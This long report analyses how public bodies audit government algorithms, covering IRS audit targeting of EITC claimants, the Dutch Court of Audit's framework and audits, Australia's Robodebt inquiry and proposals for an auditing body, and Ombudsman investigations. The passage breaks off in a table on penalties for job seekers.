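Aiming audits of Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) claimants at all missing tax would raise their total cost nearly tenfold if the number of audits stayed the same. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370 on average, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The extra tax found would exceed the extra cost, but the IRS has a limited number of trained examiners and would probably have to audit fewer claimants. There is also a case for moving audits away from low earners altogether. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income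 Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an additional dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes.

### Access by agreement

Elzayn and colleagues needed the government's cooperation to see confidential tax data. One of them worked at the IRS and another at the Treasury. Treasury economists handled the steps that required names and addresses, and gave the other researchers anonymised results. The IRS also explained its selection methods to members of the team. Before publication, the Treasury reviewed the findings to check that they did not reveal taxpayers' information or confidential details of how the IRS selects returns.

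This arrangement produced better evidence than outsiders could have gathered alone, but it restricted what the researchers could publish about the IRS's selection model. Their conclusion about that model's target rests partly on simulations with models they built themselves. The conclusion is plausible because their models used largely the same information as the IRS's and produced a similar racial gap, but readers cannot check it against the IRS's model.

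A statutory right of access would have put the researchers in a stronger position, because an agency that shares data voluntarily can refuse the next request, leave out an awkward system, or deny a second team the same files. GAO, which can demand records, was able to publish details of the scoring program itself. But legal access does not guarantee full publication, and many passages in TIGTA's report on the IRS's newer models are blacked out.

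### The agency's response and later audits

The IRS largely accepted the study's findings. In a May 2023 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Commissioner Danny Werfel wrote that the agency's own initial work supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might be audited disproportionately. He said the IRS was considering whether to focus on broader tax issues instead of EITC over-claims, and promised that it would not use estimates of race to select individuals. In a further letter that September, the IRS (2023) said its internal work had validated the general findings. It named the volume of EITC audits as a major cause of the disparity and announced a shift towards high-end tax evasion. Fewer EITC audits would reduce the overall gap, but Black claimants could still be three times as likely as other claimants to be audited unless the IRS also changed how it selected claimants.

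In April 2024, GAO questioned the IRS's use of the no-change rate, the share of audits that leave a return unchanged, to judge its selection system. The IRS treats a low rate as a sign that it rarely audits compliant taxpayers. But if a taxpayer does not respond to an audit before a refund is paid, the IRS withholds the money and records a change. Between 25 and 36 per cent of Dependent Database audits ended without a response in fiscal years 2017 to 2022.

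Suppose the IRS audits 100 people, of whom 30 never reply and 14 prove their returns correct. The official no-change rate would be 14 per cent, but the rate among people who replied would be 20 per cent. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Because the agency plans new audits partly from past results, GAO warned that it could select people who tend not to answer letters rather than people who have made errors. IRS officials responded that past research had not found large numbers of eligible people among those who failed to reply. They also estimated that the resulting overstatement of errors was similar for Black taxpayers and others.

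GAO also found faults in the software. Some risk scores differed by sex and had not changed since 2001. The scoring program combined 44 rules in a way that could lower a return's score when it triggered additional rules. If the program averaged the rules' values, for example, a return that triggered one rule worth 0.9 would score 0.9, but one that also triggered a rule worth 0.5 would score 0.7. The IRS replaced the program in 2024. In a pilot, the new model had a lower no-change rate but also selected many returns whose audits closed because the taxpayer did not respond adequately, so the lower rate may overstate the improvement. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, including separate no-change rates that exclude such cases.

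In 2025, TIGTA examined newer machine-learning models, including some for companies and large partnerships. These models learn from current returns instead of past audits and flag unusual figures. This avoids training on a biased set of audits, but an unusual figure may be correct. The IRS had tested the models before using them but had no adequate process for checking whether they worked better in practice than the methods they replaced. TIGTA recommended that the IRS continually measure the models' performance and use audit results to refine them. The IRS agreed, "subject to staffing constraints".

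Using results from audits that the models selected would bring back the selective labels problem, because those results can reveal false alarms but not the evaders a model missed. The IRS had begun one useful check by reviewing a sample of partnership returns that its model had rated as free of risk.

### Fewer auditors and less evidence

Staff cuts in 2025 made this follow-up harder. Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks* reports that 31,273 employees, about 30 per cent of the workforce, left or accepted offers to leave between January 2025 and January 2026. They included about a third of revenue agents, who examine the financial records of people and businesses. The IRS opened more than 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, according to Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*.

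NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) reports that the agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has defended its record by arguing that technology now directs audits more efficiently. It also reports that audits of partnerships fell by 76 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Better targeting could make up for some of the lost audits, but TIGTA's findings suggest that the IRS was poorly equipped to show whether it had. Revenue from audits fell by 35 per cent in fiscal 2025, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*, but audits often take years to bring in money, so that figure cannot show whether better targeting made up for the lost audits either.

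GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) reports that the IRS had 126 active AI projects in June 2025, up from the 10 it reported in 2022, while the team that governs them had lost more than three quarters of its staff. Officials told GAO that fewer audits would mean less data for training models and for updating them when tax law changes. One official said the agency might never use a model for prioritising returns, because it might not have the staff to carry out the audits.

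GAO had made 16 recommendations in three earlier reports that dealt partly with the IRS's use of AI, including the six on refundable credits. By December 2025 the IRS had implemented two of the 16. The cuts cannot explain all of the delay, since the oldest report dates from July 2023.

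## The Dutch Court of Audit's tests of government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch national audit office, developed a set of questions that it could put to any government body, whereas the US Government Accountability Office's report on tax credits dealt with one agency's systems. The Court published the questions in January 2021 in *Understanding algorithms* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2021) and has since applied them to systems as different as those for housing benefit and crime prediction.

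The Court defines an algorithm as any set of instructions that a computer follows automatically, so the term covers simple rules as well as machine learning. It first asked ministries for their most important algorithms that predict something or recommend an action. They reported 86, about a third of which made decisions automatically. Almost no ministry had a complete list of its algorithms, and several told the Court that its request was the first step towards a realistic picture of them.

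### The audit framework

Ministries had been relying on general standards for privacy and information security, none of which covered all the risks of an algorithm. The Court combined these standards with the scientific literature on machine learning in a single framework with five perspectives. Each question in it addresses a specific risk. These are some of the questions, reworded slightly, with examples of evidence that could answer them:

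| Perspective | Questions | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Does the algorithm have a clearly defined purpose? Has the agency put its agreements with suppliers in writing? Does it monitor the algorithm regularly? | Statement of purpose, supplier contract, monitoring reports |
| Model and data | Does the agency update the model when the law changes? Do the data represent the people it will be used on? Does anyone check the output? | Version history, description of the data, test results |
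| Privacy | Has the agency assessed the effects on data protection? Does it collect only the personal data it needs? Can the people affected understand the logic? | Impact assessment, register of data processing, privacy notice |
| IT general controls | Do employees lose access when they leave? Does someone test and approve changes to the code? Does the agency keep logs? | List of user accounts, change records, log files |
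| Ethics | Can a person check the decisions? Does the algorithm avoid discrimination? Can the agency explain how it works? | Answers to related questions under the other four perspectives |

IT general controls are ordinary precautions for any computer system, such as passwords and back-ups. They matter to someone contesting a decision because an agency that does not know who changed its code, or when, may be unable to establish which rules it applied to that person's case. The Court covered ethics by linking questions from the other perspectives to four principles (human autonomy, preventing harm, fairness, and explainability) rather than by writing separate questions.

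In an audit, the agency explains how it limits each risk and supplies documents to prove it. At least two auditors assess the answers, and the agency can respond with comments and further documents. The auditors rate each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and rate the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective safeguard means a high risk unless the context or another measure reduces it. For example, an agency with no reliable list of who can edit its code would start with a high risk rating, but the auditors might lower it if a second official had to approve every change. An algorithm fails if a high risk remains on any important element.

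A pass therefore means that the agency has the main risks under control. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the decisions. Auditors using the framework check whether the agency measures errors and looks for bias, but they are not required to do either themselves, so an agency with good procedures could pass with a mediocre model.

### The first test on three algorithms

The Court tested the framework on three algorithms in daily use but did not name the agencies using them. The first was a decision tree that recommended extra checks on applications from the public. The second detected unusual objects for regulators and inspectors, and the third used facial recognition to control entry to a site or building. The Court gave no verdict on any of the algorithms because the aim was to improve the framework.

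All three largely met the privacy requirements. One agency had documentation going back years, while another could not provide clear records. Programmers and privacy experts had usually helped to develop the algorithms, but lawyers and policy advisers often had not. One agency had designed its system to flag a problem with an application without giving the reason, so that officials would investigate for themselves. This may discourage officials from accepting the system's result without question, but it also makes it harder to tell an applicant what prompted the check.

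Evidence on IT controls was the hardest to obtain. In two of the three cases, officials could not adequately prove that they were controlling the risks. An outside company ran one of these systems and a shared government service ran the other, and officials had assumed that the operators were taking the right precautions. For one algorithm, the agency had not stored certain data because of privacy law, so the Court could not check afterwards whether the algorithm had met the ethical principles. The Court reported that auditors would like the law amended for complex algorithms.

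The Court nevertheless concluded that algorithms were not a "black box" for an independent auditor. This is fair for the models, whose workings its staff could examine, but less convincing for results, because the auditors could not check an outcome when the agency had kept no data about it.

### The audit of nine algorithms

In May 2022 the Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) published verdicts on nine named algorithms in *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022). It chose algorithms in current use that had a large effect on people or businesses, and where it thought improper use was most likely. It also wanted a range of policy areas and technologies. Because the Court looked for risky cases, the failure rate among them cannot be applied to the government as a whole.

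| Agency | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches number plates to names and addresses for traffic fines | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments that may be incorrect | Passed |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Rates the risk of firms' applications for Covid-19 support | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
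| Benefits department of the tax authority | Assesses applications for housing benefit | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses applications for the state pension | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when incidents are likely | Failed on several points |
| Migration directorate of the justice ministry | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed on several points |
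| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of photos for identity documents | Failed on several points |

The three algorithms that passed were technically simple. To send out traffic fines, for example, the collection agency takes names and addresses from the vehicle authority. The agency had a written agreement with the authority on service quality, and regularly monitored availability, performance and faults.

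None of the six agencies that failed knew whether access to the algorithm and its data was limited to the staff who needed it. This is a serious weakness in a system as large as the one for benefits, whose housing benefit rules the Court audited. That system calculates €15.8 billion a year in payments to 5.7 million households, according to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The Court identified a risk of unauthorised changes at the six agencies but gave no example of anyone having made one.

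The police algorithm was trained on past crime data, so it could have been biased towards the places that officers already watched most closely. The police had not checked for this bias or assessed the effects on privacy. They had also collected data on nationality, although the algorithm did not use it.

In the Covid-19 scheme, the software approved low-risk applications automatically and the money arrived within five days. Officials examined the rest, and only they could refuse an application. The agency used its experience to improve the model, but it had not analysed how its awards differed from what firms had applied for. The Court said it was therefore unclear whether the agency was approving and refusing the right applications. To find out, someone would have had to reassess a sample of them.

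### The passport-photo algorithm

The National Office for Identity Data had hired an outside supplier to develop and manage the software that checks photos. The contract had no clear terms on the algorithm, and the office did not know which features of a photo the software considered. It therefore could not check whether the software still worked as intended. The Court warned that the algorithm might, for instance, reject photos of people of a certain nationality more often. The Court did not find that this was happening, but the office could not rule it out.

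The office could have tested for such a difference without seeing the code. Suppose it had submitted 1,000 acceptable photos from each of two groups, and the software had rejected 20 from the first and 60 from the second. The office would have known that the software wrongly rejected photos from the second group three times as often, and could have demanded a correction. It would have needed a suitable set of photos and a contract obliging the supplier to cooperate.

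### The joint guide on machine learning

Audit offices had little guidance on auditing algorithms when the Dutch framework appeared, as *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* explains in the INTOSAI Journal, the journal of the international association of national audit offices. The offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom had also written a joint guide, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, for systems that learn from data.

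The guide is more technical than the Dutch framework and shows auditors how to test a model themselves. Besides reading documents and code, they can retrain the model to check the performance the agency reported, or build a different model for comparison. They can also calculate whether the agency's model makes more errors for some groups than for others. For example, if an agency reports an error rate of 5 per cent and the auditors get 12 per cent from the same data, they have found a problem they could have missed by reading only the documents.

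To gather this extra evidence, the auditors need data scientists, the original data and enough documentation to repeat the agency's work. They also need reliable outcomes to test against, which biased inspection records cannot provide. The guide's methods would add little for a fixed rule such as an income limit, where auditors mainly need to check that the code matches the law.

### The risks of withdrawing an algorithm

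Two systems that the Court had initially selected were no longer in use when the audit began. One was a risk model that the benefits department had used since April 2013 to choose applications for manual review. The department stopped using it in July 2020 because it did not meet data-protection requirements. The Dutch data-protection authority also found that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory.

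The other was a pilot that the Social Insurance Bank ran in 2019 to detect misuse of personal care budgets, which people use to buy their own care. The results were promising, but the health minister halted the pilot because using it nationwide would have required a change in the law. By early 2022 the government had still not said whether it would propose one.

The Court warned that withdrawing algorithms also has drawbacks. The benefits model had picked out the applications most likely to contain errors and matched their number to the staff available. Without it, the department needed more people to do the checks. The organisations that provide care budgets lacked warnings of possible misuse and had to do more work by hand.

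These drawbacks are real, but the Court did not estimate how many errors or how much fraud went undetected as a result. They also do not justify keeping an unlawful model in use. While it develops a replacement, an agency could check a random selection of applications, as the IRS does with some tax returns, though it would probably find fewer errors per check.

### What the Court can demand and what it can compel

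The Dutch Government Accounts Act lets the Court examine the records of central government bodies when its work requires it. In the 2022 audit, the Court could inspect the models and explain in outline how they worked. It had difficulty where a supplier held the information, an agency had not documented its safeguards, or nobody had kept the data. A right to see records does not help in the last two cases, so the Court recommended that agencies write monitoring and other requirements into their contracts from the start.

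The Court cannot order a minister to fix an algorithm or stop using it, so it relies on ministers and parliament to get one changed. It has a constitutional duty to approve the national accounts, as *Staat van de rijksverantwoording 2025* (Algemene Rekenkamer) notes, but that approval concerns public money.

Six algorithms failed the Court's tests in 2022. The state secretary for digitalisation quickly asked ministries to have their own information and privacy officers consider whether these algorithms could remain in use until the agencies had dealt with the shortcomings. Based on the officers' assessments, she concluded that they could. This was a reasonable interim step, but it meant that officials within the government decided whether the Court's findings were serious enough to stop a system.

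Several agencies did not fully accept the findings. The Court replied that its requirements came from existing laws and standards, and called the responses of the police and the migration directorate worrying. It could only suggest that the responsible minister tell them to address the risks.

The audits had more influence on general policy. The government told the Tweede Kamer that it would partly base its own algorithm guidance on the Court's framework. In a motion on data management, a member of the house also cited the poor access control at six of the nine agencies.

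### The 2024 survey of AI

By 2024 the Court had made algorithms part of its yearly audits of several ministries, including justice, defence and infrastructure. That October it published a broader survey, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024). The Court asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they were using or had tried in the previous five years. All responded, reporting 433 systems. Of these, 120 were in use, 167 were current experiments, 141 had been discontinued, and the status of the other five was unknown.

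The survey counted only systems that learn from data, so it left out rule-based programs such as the one for housing benefit and would probably have missed most of the nine algorithms in the 2022 audit. The Court also relied on the organisations' answers without checking whether they were complete or correct.

The organisations had assessed the risks of 132 of the 287 systems in use or under trial, or 46 per cent. They had not assessed 81, and did not know whether they had assessed the other 74. Some explained that an experiment was at too early a stage, but a third of the systems they considered high-risk also had no assessment. They did not know whether 42 of the 120 systems in use were performing as expected.

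The organisations also estimated how each system would be classified under the EU's AI Act, which imposes strict requirements on high-risk systems and few or none on the rest. They rated 155 of the 287 systems minimal risk, 60 limited risk and 30 high risk, and left 42 unclassified. The Court pointed out that they had an incentive to choose a low category to avoid the strict requirements.

The survey does not show how often anyone acted on this incentive. Three organisations put systems for comparing fingerprints in three different categories, but the Act classifies systems by their use, so all three could have been right. Organisations also have some reason to resist the incentive, because the government told the Tweede Kamer that misjudging a high-risk system could lead to penalties. That threat will be effective only if a supervisor checks the classifications.

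Inspection and enforcement accounted for 82 of the 433 systems, including experiments and discontinued ones. Some regulators used risk models to choose which places to inspect, and agencies that pay benefits or grants used them to choose whom to check for fraud. The CIBG, which keeps the register of health professionals, had a model that selected re-registration applications less likely to meet the legal requirements. The food and product safety authority was experimenting with 16 systems, including one that predicted fraudulent manure shipments.

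### Algorithm registers and later audits

An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems that government bodies use. Amsterdam had already set one up when the Court suggested in 2022 that registers could help inform the public. They can also help auditors, who cannot choose a fair sample of systems without knowing which ones exist.

The national register contained only 22 of the 433 AI systems in the 2024 survey, or 5 per cent. This figure overstates the gap because the total included experiments and discontinued systems, and agencies did not have to register everything. But even if all 22 were in use, they made up just 18 per cent of the 120 systems then in use. Government policy was to publish all AI systems with a significant impact by the end of 2025.

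After the survey, members of the lower house asked the government when all 82 inspection and enforcement systems would appear in the register (Tweede Kamer, 2024). The upper house sent questions about the survey in February 2025 and received answers that May, according to *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (Eerste Kamer, 2025).

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, called for a compulsory register in *AVG Onderzoek* (Bits of Freedom, 2025), a study of municipalities. It also wanted municipalities to publish their impact assessments, and rejected the argument that this would reveal sensitive information. That argument has some merit for inspection systems, because a firm that knows exactly what raises its score may be able to avoid an inspection. But a register can state a system's purpose, data sources and latest evaluation without publishing the weight of each factor.

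Registers will be of limited use if nobody has time to examine the systems on them. *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) found that local and regional authorities use most of the Dutch public sector's AI systems, and that the audit offices, ombudsmen and elected councils overseeing these authorities have limited capacity and expertise. The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national body, also has many other subjects to cover. It reports that it issued 61 publications in 2025, including 30 audit reports. For its audit of that year, it chose to examine algorithms at Customs and at the police, whose response three years earlier had been worrying.

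## Australia's plan for an auditing body after Robodebt

Australia has considered giving one body the specific task of auditing automated decisions, whereas the Netherlands Court of Audit examines algorithms alongside many other subjects. A royal commission, which is a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, proposed the idea in July 2023 after investigating Robodebt, an automated debt scheme. The government had not put it into practice by September 2026.

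### How income averaging created debts

Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to find people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their earnings. The benefits department compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where it lacked fortnightly details, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year, a method called income averaging.

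Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100. Daniel earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or $26,000 in all, and then loses his job. He claims the full benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings. Erin earns $1,000 a fortnight all year, also $26,000 in all. She claims the full benefit for the same 13 fortnights and conceals her earnings.

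Averaging gives each of them an income of $26,000 ÷ 26, or $1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would be $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100), or $50. Both therefore appear to have received $450 too much in each of the 13 fortnights.

| | Real income per fortnight on benefit | Benefit due | Benefit paid | Real debt | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | $0 | $500 | $500 | $0 | $5,850 |
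| Erin | $1,000 | $50 | $500 | $5,850 | $5,850 |

The result is right for Erin but wrong for Daniel, who owes nothing. The two cases look the same in an annual total. The error also tends to go against the claimant, because people usually claim benefits in fortnights when they earn less than their average.

People could correct the figure with payslips, but the department often asked about jobs they had held years earlier. The law based the benefit on a person's earnings in each fortnight, so an average alone could not establish a debt. The royal commission found the scheme unlawful. The scheme wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money, according to *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), a page on the website of independent MP Kate Chaney.

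An auditor who checked only the code would have found that its arithmetic was correct. To find the fault, the auditor would have had to ask what the law required or compare some of the debts, probably no more than a few dozen, with real payslips.

### The two recommendations

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, two of which deal directly with oversight of automated decisions. In recommendation 17.1, the Commission proposed that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It also said that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear path to a review, that departmental websites should explain the process in plain language, and that agencies should make their algorithms and business rules available for independent experts to examine. Business rules are the conditions that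 software applies, such as an instruction to divide annual income by 26.

In recommendation 17.2, the Commission proposed that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, with the power to monitor and audit automated decision-making. The body would examine the technical aspects of each process and its effects on fairness, bias and "client usability", or how easily people can deal with the system.

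That list does not include lawfulness, which was Robodebt's central failing. The Commission addressed legality mainly through the government's internal procedures. It recommended, for example, that new policy proposals state whether they need a change in the law, and that the government take legal advice on data exchanges between the benefits agency and the tax office. These steps rely on officials to raise legal problems with their own plans. An auditing body would be a stronger safeguard if it also had to check whether the code applied the law.

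Both recommendations use the word "consider", so a government can follow them without creating anything. But in 17.1 the word applies only to the legal framework, and the Commission said plainly that agencies should offer review, explain their systems and let experts examine their rules.

### What the government did

In November 2023 the government promised to consider a legal framework and a statutory agency to audit automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. A year later, the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed both recommendations as accepted and "ongoing". By then the government was promising only to "consider" all of recommendation 17.1, including the parts that the Commission had said should be done. It had also replaced the call to make business rules and algorithms available with a looser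 aim of transparency about how automated processes operate. An agency could meet that aim with a general description that would not let an expert check individual results.

The Commission used firmer language about the Commonwealth Ombudsman. It recommended a legal duty on agency heads and staff to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and an information-gathering power equivalent to the Auditor-General's. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 22, 2024-25* describes a bill that contained such a duty and expanded the Ombudsman's information powers. In *Action to stop Robodebt happening again*, Mark Dreyfus, then attorney-general, announced that the government had legislated these changes, less than two years after the Commission reported. The firmer wording may explain part of the difference in speed, since a promise to consider something has no obvious deadline, but amending the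 powers of one office is also easier than writing rules for every agency.

The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on a framework from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. Its summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (August 2025), reports 41 submissions, 20 survey responses and eight roundtable meetings. Eighteen of the 20 survey respondents thought it very important that people could ask for a review of an automated decision. Eleven wanted agencies to be able to adapt the rules, while seven wanted the same rules everywhere. Twenty volunteers cannot represent the public, but their answers suggest that a single framework may need room for different kinds of decision.

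Participants in the wider consultation also favoured ongoing monitoring, correction of errors and audits. The department did not propose a body to carry out the audits. Its only stated next step was to consider the feedback as it developed the framework.

In July 2026 the government made the framework one of five AI safety priorities and put the attorney-general in charge of it, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported. In a statement published by the Attorney-General's Department, ministers said its purpose was to regulate automated decision-making within federal agencies. That description is broader than the Commission's "government services" and could more clearly include agencies that license and inspect businesses, but it does not mention an auditing body. Henry Fraser, of Queensland University of Technology's law school, criticised the announcement as a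 renewed commitment to something the Commission had recommended three years earlier.

Without a general law, safeguards depend on the statute that authorises each system. In March 2026 the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal legislation, updated its guidance, under which new provisions on automated decisions are expected to include transparency measures and safeguards. But parliament can still authorise automation that a general framework might restrict. A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, would let computers exercise discretion and make evaluative judgements, iTnews reported. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that the bill lacked adequate protection against wrong or unlawful decisions and would make automated decisions harder to review.

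### The private member's bill

Kate Chaney MP introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she argued that governments should check automated decisions without waiting for public complaints. Her main example was the aged-care tool that assessors could not override, which the Ombudsman was already investigating. She acknowledged in parliament that automation can make routine decisions faster and more consistent, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*.

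The bill would give the existing Ombudsman review and audit functions and create a public register of automated systems, according to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a website that tracks the Australian parliament. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating significant decisions, tell the people affected and give them a meaningful explanation. High-risk systems would need a human override. The bill would also prohibit unlawful automation and, with some exceptions, stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements.

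These rules would have caught Robodebt at more than one stage. A risk assessment might have included someone like Daniel, whose income was uneven, and a meaningful explanation would have told him that the department had averaged his earnings. The Ombudsman could then have examined whether other people's debts had the same fault. Monique Ryan, the member of parliament who seconded the bill, similarly objected to using averages in health care. She said in the Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* that "there's no such thing as an average patient".

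OPAX's summary does not specify what access rights the Ombudsman would have in an audit. The office's strengthened general powers should help it obtain records and testimony, but they may not secure a working copy of a system that a supplier owns. A explicit legal right to such a copy would avoid a dispute over access in every audit.

OPAX records no formal votes on the bill and no stage after 7 September, when it was introduced and its second-reading debate opened. According to the page on Kate Chaney's website, the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards. A spokesperson for the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, said the department was still consulting to make the framework "appropriate, effective, and durable". A private member's bill has little chance of becoming law without government support. By contrast, a bill about settlement payments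 from a Robodebt class action passed both houses within eight days that month, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

### What agencies disclose

In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees privacy and freedom of information, published a review of what 23 agencies had disclosed on their websites about automated decision-making. All 23 are authorised by law to automate decisions, and they reportedly included the tax office and the Clean Energy Regulator. Freedom-of-information law requires Australian agencies to publish information about their operations.

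| Disclosure | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Stated that they automated decisions | 4 |
| Mentioned automation without confirming that they used it | 9 |
| Neither | 10 |

iTnews reported that none of the 23 agencies published a policy or guidelines on how they used automation, and that even the four that confirmed using it did not explain clearly how. The OAIC recommended that agencies state which decisions they automate, with examples, and what principles they apply.

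The page on Kate Chaney's website describes all 23 agencies as using automated decision-making, but iTnews describes them as authorised to use it. Some of the other 19 may therefore have had nothing to disclose. The OAIC could not determine from websites alone whether they did. It would have had to ask each agency for a list of its systems and check some of the answers against contracts or computer records.

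From 10 December 2026, organisations will also have to include key details of their automated decision-making in their privacy policies, under privacy reforms that Australia's Parliament passed in 2024. In June 2026 the OAIC was developing guidance on transparency in automated decisions, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers.

The duty will help people find out that software may affect them, and an auditor could use the policies to start a list of systems. But the duty concerns personal information, so it may not cover a program that scores companies on their safety records. A privacy policy describes a system in general terms, so Daniel could have read that the department used tax data to check benefits and still not have known that it had averaged his income.

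### A new body or an existing one

The Commission left open whether the government should create a new body or expand an existing one. The best reason for a new body is that it could specialise, hiring lawyers, statisticians and software engineers and building experience across agencies. It could also choose which systems to audit by the harm they might do, whereas an office that handles complaints has to spend much of its time on whatever arrives. A separate budget would make it harder to postpone audits when complaints rise.

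Expanding the Ombudsman's office would be quicker, since it already oversees federal agencies and can open investigations on its own initiative. The Commonwealth Ombudsman says part of the office's purpose is to provide assurance that agencies act with integrity and treat people fairly, which is close to what the Commission wanted from an auditing body. Complaints would help auditors decide where to look. If 40 people reported the same strange calculation, the auditors could test the rule behind it and then look for others it affected who had not complained.

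The Ombudsman investigated Robodebt while it was running and did not stop it, which is an argument against relying on the Ombudsman. But as Dreyfus recounted, the Commission found that some officials and agencies had behaved in ways designed to mislead the Ombudsman and impede the investigation. A new body with the same powers could have met the same obstruction. Understanding the error also didn't require advanced technical skills, because the calculation was a simple division. For a scheme like this, honest answers and the right legal question matter more than data science. A statistical risk score would be harder to examine, and the Ombudsman would need specialists to do it.

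The OAIC's review of websites shows that it has relevant experience too. In its submission to the 2024 consultation, *AGD consultation paper use of automated decision making by government*, the office called for effective regulatory oversight and for reforms that fit with existing privacy and freedom-of-information law. It would be a natural choice to check whether agencies disclose their systems. It is less suited to judging the decisions themselves, because an agency can protect people's data and describe its software accurately and still calculate the wrong debt.

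A new auditing body could duplicate existing oversight. A benefits agency might have to answer to the Ombudsman about complaints, the OAIC about privacy, the national audit office about spending, and the new body about its algorithms, and all four might ask for the same documents. They could reduce the duplication by sharing records and agreeing who leads each inquiry. They would also need to tell the public where to take a complaint, since someone with a wrong debt is unlikely to know whether the software, the data or an official caused it.

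Cost is a reason to expand the Ombudsman's role, but only if the funding is enough for the work. The changes to the Ombudsman's powers came with $2.3 million over four years and $700,000 in continuing funding, according to Public Spectrum, a trade publication about government. That is less than $600,000 a year over the first four years, and it has to cover stronger investigations of systemic problems of every kind. It might pay for a few specialists, but not for regular audits of dozens of agencies. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which tests AI systems and advises across government, received $29.9 million over four years, and Fraser considers even that too little for its duties.

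A specialist unit inside the Ombudsman's office therefore looks like the better choice, provided it has its own budget and a legal duty to audit at set intervals. It could get technical help from the AI Safety Institute when auditing complex models.

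## The Australian Ombudsman's investigations of automated decisions

The Commonwealth Ombudsman already investigates automated decisions under its general powers. In 2025 and 2026 it published reports on software that cancelled unemployment benefits, software that cancelled a visa, and an algorithm that decides how much home care older Australians receive. The Ombudsman was good at showing that an agency had acted unlawfully or unreasonably, and why, but was less able to show how often a system gave the wrong result.

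### The Ombudsman's powers

Under the Ombudsman Act 1976, the office can investigate a complaint or open an investigation on its own motion. It uses section 8 of the Act to question agencies and request information. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2021) quotes an earlier report in which the Ombudsman used that section to examine the Income Compliance Program, the later name for Robodebt. The analysis depended on material from Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. Agencies now also have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, which Parliament introduced after the Robodebt inquiry.

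The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) explains that section 15 lets the Ombudsman conclude that an agency acted unlawfully, unreasonably or unjustly, recommend remedies and ask for a response by a set date. The conclusion is formally an opinion that does not reverse the agency's decision, and the agency can reject the recommendations.

Agencies usually accept the Ombudsman's recommendations, but acceptance doesn't reliably lead to change. The Commonwealth and ACT Ombudsman's *Did They Do What They Said They Would?* (2022) followed up 77 recommendations from reports published between July 2019 and June 2021. Agencies had accepted 73 and implemented 32. Some agencies do better, such as the National Disability Insurance Agency, which accepted 12 of 14 recommendations on wheelchairs and other assistive technology and had carried out all 12 by April 2026, according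 to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Actions Speak Volume 13* (2026).

### Demerits and penalties for job seekers

The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises people on income support who do not complete required tasks, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy. Services Australia reduces and cancels payments, and private employment service providers set most people's tasks. A largely automated computer system connects these decisions.

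The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes the steps:

| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| First missed task without a valid reason | One demerit, and a move from the Green Zone to the Warning Zone |
| Third demerit | The provider interviews the person to check that the tasks are suitable |
| Fifth demerit | Services Australia makes its own assessment and, if it finds the person capable of the tasks, moves them to the Penalty Zone |
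| First missed task in the Penalty Zone without a reasonable excuse | Loss of one week's payment |
| Second | Loss of two weeks' payment |
| Third | Cancellation, followed by four weeks without payment and a new application |

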